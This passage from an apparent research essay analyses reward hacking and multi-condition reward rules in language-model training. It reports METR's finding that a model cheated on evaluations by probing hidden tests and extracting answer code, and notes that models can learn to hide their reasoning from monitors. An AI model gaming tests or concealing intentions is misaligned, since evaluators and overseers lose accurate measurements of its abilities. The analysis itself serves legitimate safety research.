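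The researchers measured violations with the same checks they used for the penalties, so a model that learned to write a plausible paragraph unrelated to its choice would break neither rule and count as a success. Fifteen people compared answers and preferred the trained Llama model's more than five times as often as the original model's. This suggests the answers became clearer, but the comparison did not include the model trained without penalties, so it can't isolate the penalties' effect.

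### Step scores only when every answer fails

Even a single verifier can make rewards too rare to learn from. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight will be wrong about 66% of the time. They then get the same reward, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. A process reward model could provide those differences by scoring each reasoning step, but a policy can learn to exploit those scores.

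*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the step scores only when the verifier rejects every answer to a problem. If the verifier accepts some answers and rejects others, its verdicts alone determine the update. Multiplicative gating, by contrast, gives the secondary rewards only to answers that are at least partly correct.

When the step scores do apply, each step gets credit for its own score and those of all later steps. The method then compares each credit with the average for that problem, as GRPO does with rewards. A stylistic habit would therefore earn something only if it raised the credit of some answers more than others.

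The table gives the percentage of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved after different kinds of training. GSM8K contains school mathematics, and the other two tests contain competition problems.

| Training reward | AMC | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 15.1 | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| Product of the step scores | 3.6 | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| Product of the step scores, only when every answer fails | 25.3 | 71.0 | 39.6 |
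| VeriGate's step credits, always | 7.2 | 67.7 | 34.0 |
| VeriGate's step credits, only when every answer fails | 27.7 | 72.1 | 41.6 |

Using the product of the step scores as the reward was harmful. On a set of hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while the number of correct answers hardly changed. Restricting the step scores to problems without a correct answer prevented most of this harm, however the researchers calculated the scores. The full method improved on the verifier alone by about 20% on average over six tests, but most of the gain came from AMC and one other test. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller and the GSM8K score did not improve.

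A second process reward model, not used in training, also scored VeriGate's reasoning higher than that of the policy trained on the product (0.14 versus 0.03). Both policies were correct less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so the evidence of better reasoning depends on the second model's scores.

Agrawal and colleagues assumed the verifier was trustworthy and did not test VeriGate with one that accepts wrong answers. If seven of eight programs fail a test suite and the eighth passes by returning stored answers, VeriGate reinforces the eighth exactly as ordinary training would. VeriGate also relies on step scores for the hardest problems, where the researchers found those scores least accurate. All their experiments were in mathematics.

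### Cheating on the tests that measure a model

Deployed models can exploit tests so often that their abilities become hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

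| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Excluding the cheating attempts also left no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The results come from an evaluation, so they don't show whether OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour.

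Penalising a model when a monitor finds signs of cheating in its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). METR therefore considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train against the model's reasoning, and that the misbehaviour was fairly open. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

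## When passing every condition implies the target

A conjunctive rule would be completely reliable if no bad output could pass every condition. Each condition could still have false passes, as long as no output was a false pass on all of them. Few real rules meet this standard, so developers have to rely on weaker assumptions:

- Good outputs pass all the conditions much more often than bad outputs do.
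- The same holds for whichever bad outputs training comes to favour.
- A high score usually comes from real quality and not from a large error.
- The conditions cover every quality that matters.
- An output has to meet all the conditions at the same time.

### Filtering a fixed pool

Suppose 1% of a large pool of model outputs are good. Good outputs pass each condition 95% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. Within each group, passing one condition makes passing another no more likely.

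| Conditions | Good outputs that pass all | Bad outputs that pass all | Share of accepted outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 4 | 81% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 1 in 10 billion | almost 100% |

Before filtering, there is one good output for every 99 bad ones. Each condition multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so after three conditions there are nearly nine good outputs for every bad one.

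Requiring every condition also rejects good outputs. With ten conditions, it rejects about 40% of them, although four conditions are enough to make 99% of accepted outputs good. Requiring any eight of the ten would reject only about 1% of good outputs, and more than 99.99% of accepted outputs would still be good. But an exploit would then only have to satisfy the eight conditions that are easiest to fake.

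The filter can still work when the conditions are somewhat dependent. Its accuracy depends on how often each condition rejects the bad outputs that passed the earlier ones. If the second and third conditions each let through half of those, only 26% of the accepted outputs are good, instead of 90%. A condition that lets through 95% of them adds nothing, even if it rejects most bad outputs overall. Developers should therefore test a new condition on bad outputs that the existing conditions accept.

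Among good outputs, dependence is useful. If the same 5% of good outputs fail every condition, then ten conditions reject only that 5%.

### Training on what passes

Suppose the pool also contains an exploit that makes up 0.1% of outputs and always passes all three conditions. Ordinary bad outputs make up another 98.9%. Filtering once still works fairly well, since 81% of the accepted outputs are good.

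Training repeats the selection many times. Suppose that after each round, the policy produces each kind of output in proportion to the number of outputs of that kind that passed. Each round then multiplies the share of good outputs by 0.857, the share of ordinary bad outputs by 0.001 and the share of the exploit by 1, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The reward in the table is the percentage of outputs that pass all three conditions.

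| Rounds | Good | Exploit | Other bad | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1% |
| 1 | 81.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 79% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 87% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 88% |
| 15 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 0.0% | 93% |
| 30 | 9.0% | 91.0% | 0.0% | 99% |

The share of good outputs peaks after two rounds, but the reward keeps rising. The exploit becomes as common as good outputs after about 15 rounds and ten times as common after about 30. Its ratio to good outputs grows by about 17% each round, only because good outputs sometimes fail a condition and the exploit never does. Adding conditions that the exploit also passes speeds this up. With ten such conditions, good outputs pass all ten 60% of the time, and the exploit overtakes them within five rounds.

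A KL penalty can stop this process early. If the reward is the logarithm of the pass rate, training to the optimum with a penalty of weight β has the same effect as 1/β rounds, so the exploit catches up when β is about 0.07.

The example simplifies by treating all good outputs as one kind. A real policy might learn to write the kind of good output that reliably passes, which would slow the exploit down. It might also find exploits that were not in the original pool.

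### Why independence in the original pool doesn't help

Testing the conditions on the original pool would hardly reveal the exploit, because nobody could distinguish its effect from chance. Among 1,000 bad outputs, about one would be the exploit. About 11 would pass the first and second conditions, compared with 10 if the conditions were independent, and about two would pass all three, compared with one.

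After one round of training, half of the bad outputs are the exploit. Among bad outputs that pass the first condition, the share that also pass the second has risen from 11% to 92%. The conditions are no longer independent because training has changed which bad outputs the policy writes.

Even if the three conditions were perfectly independent, which Eckhardt and Lee's argument makes unlikely, one bad output in a thousand would still pass all of them. These outputs are rare when the conditions are used only as a filter, but a policy trained to meet the conditions will produce more such outputs if it can learn what they have in common. The conditions can therefore work as a filter, where the average pass rate of bad outputs matters, and still fail in training, which depends on the bad outputs that pass most often.

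Strong optimisation therefore requires conditions chosen so that an output that wrongly passes one will fail another. Precision and recall came close to this in the experiments on access rules by Arunkumar and colleagues, where citing too many features raised recall but lowered precision. Against a known exploit, adding one imperfect condition can be enough. If the exploit passes a fourth condition half the time and good outputs pass it 95% of the time, the exploit loses about 39% relative to the good outputs in every round. Developers have to look at the policy's current outputs to find such a condition.

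### When errors are larger than differences in quality

Many conditions require a score to exceed a threshold. An output can do this because it is good or because the score is wrong. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post on the mathematics of proxies, models this as

score = true value + error,

where the error is independent of the true value. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare.

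On a bell curve, extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the average are also more than five above it. Extreme values become rare more slowly under a power law. With an exponent of 2, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², so a quarter of the values above 100 also exceed 200, and a quarter of those above 1,000 also exceed 2,000. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

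*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about this model. Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, and extreme errors are so much more likely than extreme true values that the ratio of their probabilities grows faster than the threshold for counting as extreme. Then a sufficiently high score almost always comes from one huge error, and the average true value of the selected outputs falls back to that of random outputs. If errors instead become rare as quickly as on a bell curve, and true value has no upper bound, the average true value grows without limit.

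Neither work covers a rule that requires several scores to be high, but the results extend to it easily. Suppose k scores measure the same true value, each with its own independent error. All of them exceed the threshold exactly when the lowest one does, and the lowest score is the true value plus the lowest error. If each error exceeds x with probability x^−a, then

chance that the lowest error exceeds x = (x^−a)^k = x^−ka.

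So k conditions act like a single condition whose errors have exponent ka. If true value also follows a power law, with exponent b, very high scores come mostly from true value when ka is greater than b, and mostly from errors when ka is smaller. (If ka is smaller by less than 1, errors still account for most of the selected outputs, but the few excellent ones are good enough to raise the average.)

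The table uses a = 2, b = 5.5 and a threshold of 100. With these values, the chance that the true value exceeds 100 is 1 in 100 billion.

| Conditions | Chance that every error exceeds 100 | More likely source of a score above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Error, by 10 million to 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | Error, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | True value, by 10 to 1 |

Here the third condition changes selection from useless to effective. But if true value follows a bell curve, no number of conditions is enough, because extreme true values eventually become rarer than x^−ka for every k. Adding conditions then only raises the threshold above which errors dominate.

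A comment under the post suggests averaging many independent evaluations to smooth out heavy tails. Averaging helps with moderate errors, but it leaves the tail exponent unchanged because one huge error can pull up the average. With three errors of exponent 2, the chance that their average exceeds 100 is about 1 in 30,000, while the chance that their minimum exceeds 100 is 1 in a trillion.

The advantage of the minimum depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose the three scores also share an error that follows the same power law but is only a hundredth of the size. The chance that this shared error exceeds 100 is 1 in 100 million, which is a thousand times the chance that the true value does. The commenter also thought real independence would be very hard to achieve, since even separate human raters have a lot in common.

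### What reward models' errors look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that roughly followed a bell curve on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Its scores on 30,000 random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling scored very highly. The best they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would reach a KL distance of over 13, and the policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

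These measurements suggest that the errors aren't heavy-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. If the errors were also independent of true value, more optimisation would keep improving the answers. Since overoptimisation is common, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on true value.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong, in which making a grader more accurate on the best outputs makes selection worse. True value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The grader is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, but its errors on the ordinary outputs in between follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary outputs with large positive errors, so the average true value of the selected outputs can't keep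 rising with the score. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the score rises, but the calculation gives 1, because selection favours the best of the ordinary outputs. If the grader had made such errors on every output, those that scored 10 would have had an average true value of 2, and the average would have kept rising with the score.

Requiring several conditions would help in this example. The chance that k graders with independent errors are all wrong by a large amount x falls roughly like e^(−kx²/8), while the chance of a true value that large falls like e^(−x²/2). It therefore takes at least five graders for very high scores to come mostly from excellent outputs again.

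Heavy-tailed errors would also weaken the KL penalty. Suppose errors exceed a million with a chance of 1 in a trillion, and a policy raises that chance to 1 in 100,000. Its average reward rises by at least 10, but its KL distance is only about 0.00015. A conjunctive rule that gives a reward of 1 or 0 prevents this, because no output can receive an enormous reward. But such a rule also can't reflect enormous differences in true value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, where a capped reward would remove the incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

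### Qualities that no condition covers

When errors are independent of true value, selection may achieve nothing, but on average it can't make the outputs worse than random ones. Selection can make outputs worse than random if raising the proxy comes at the expense of something else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this case with a model in which people value several attributes of the world but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another.

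Their main example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy rewards only ad revenue and engagement quality. The table shows a possible path, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
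|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. It becomes harmful once all four attributes are equal. Adding diversity to the proxy would raise the final value to 17.3, still slightly below the starting value.

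Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove that overall value can eventually fall below any given level. The second result requires that going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

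Their proofs assume that the proxy always rises when one of its attributes rises. A conjunctive rule with thresholds doesn't work this way, because it gives no extra reward once an output has met every threshold. If the rule requires revenue and quality of at least 5, a system can meet it while leaving diversity and well-being at 5 as well. The rule doesn't stop the system from reducing them further, but it gives the system no reason to. Thresholds of 7 would remove most of this benefit, because meeting them uses 98 of the 100 units, so diversity and well-being could be at most 1 each.

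The model pessimistically assumes that every improvement makes something else worse. Another comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that real systems can often become more efficient, improving one thing without harming another. The qualities people care about also tend to occur together. For a policy of limited ability, writing a good answer may be easier than writing one that has nine good qualities but lacks the tenth. Requiring many conditions can then protect qualities that none of the conditions mentions, though this protection weakens as the policy gets better at producing some qualities without the others.

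### How much a rule can leave out

A cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues shows how little a proxy can safely omit. Suppose an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen matter equally, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a higher reward never means fewer clean rooms. But it isn't safe to reward it for the attic alone, because it will then prefer cleaning only the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms.

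The same reasoning applies to a conjunctive rule. Suppose n rooms matter equally and the rule requires m particular rooms to be clean. The worst result it accepts has m clean rooms, and the best result it rejects has n − 1. So if the rule leaves out two or more rooms, it ranks some worse result above a better one.

This standard is very strict. If a rule requires eight particular rooms out of ten, it rejects a robot that cleans nine but misses a required one. The rule undervalues the robot's work, but that doesn't mean training will produce dirty houses. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counts such cases, even though behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward is usually less worrying than the reverse. But they prove that considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward doesn't solve the problem, because their theorem about random mixtures of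 behaviours still applies.

### Revising the conditions as the policy changes

If a rule can't cover everything, developers can change it during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest including the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, the value added per unit is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start, it is 0.25 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so a proxy based on revenue and quality is the right choice. The developers should stop at the balanced stage, when the value added per unit is 0.1 for all four attributes.

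They prove that this approach improves overall value as long as each step is small and the system doesn't waste resources. Without the assumption about waste, the system could sacrifice a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

The other remedy they consider is a system that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard because developers would have to protect attributes they haven't identified. A KL penalty does this crudely by discouraging all changes. In the model, combining the two remedies works best. If developers repeatedly choose the most and least valuable attributes for the proxy and hold the others fixed, the system eventually reaches the best possible state.

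### Passing the conditions one at a time

Even a complete set of conditions can fail if an output doesn't have to meet them all at once. In *Sequential Strategic Screening*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) study applicants who know the tests they face and can, with some effort, change their measured features without becoming more qualified. In their model, the qualified applicants are exactly those who would pass every test without changing anything.

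Suppose a lender uses two tests from one of the paper's examples, in which the features could stand for savings and card use. The first test requires 4 × savings − 3 × card use to be at least 1, and the second requires card use to be at least 1. An applicant starts at 0 on both features, and the cost of a change is the straight-line distance between the old and new values.

If the lender applies both tests at once, the easiest way to pass is to raise both features to 1, which takes about 1.41 units of effort. If the second test comes later, the applicant can raise savings to 0.25, pass the first test and then raise card use to 1. This takes only 1.25 units, and the final combination would fail the first test. Cohen and colleagues call this zig-zagging.

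Taking the tests one after the other saves little here, but the saving can be arbitrarily large when one test rewards raising a feature and another rewards lowering it. In another of their examples, an applicant can pass two tests in sequence at a cost of 3, while passing them together can cost 300, or any larger amount, depending on how the designer sets the tests. Passing them together requires a large increase in a feature that counts slightly towards both. An applicant who takes them in sequence can instead raise a second feature for the first test and lower it again for the next.

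Zig-zagging can't help an applicant if raising a feature never turns a pass into a fail. This rule doesn't hold for the lender's first test, because more card use can make an applicant fail it. If the rule holds for every test, passing them one after another costs as much as passing them together, at least when the cost of a change is a distance of this kind.

The problem can also arise with language models. A coding agent could pass a security scan and then change the program to pass its tests, reintroducing the flaw the scan was meant to catch. Rerunning every check on the final version prevents this. Meta's experiment with Love reactions had a related weakness, since no answer had to satisfy every reward.

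Cohen and colleagues also consider making the tests stricter. If no applicant can spend more than 0.5 on changes, the lender can keep out every unqualified applicant by raising the requirement for card use from 1 to 1.5 and moving the other threshold by the same distance. Qualified applicants near the old thresholds then have to change their features too, and those who can't do so within the 0.5 limit lose the loan. As long as none of the tests is redundant, these thresholds accept the largest number of qualified applicants of any straight-line thresholds that admit no unqualified ones.

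Applying the stricter tests one after another accepts more qualified applicants than applying them together, because zig-zagging makes passing easier for qualified applicants too. But the lender has to know how far applicants can move. In training, this limit corresponds roughly to how far the policy can move from its starting point, so a margin that is wide enough early on may be too narrow later. The guarantee also requires tests that are perfectly accurate before anyone tries to game them, and no reward model or rubric is that accurate.
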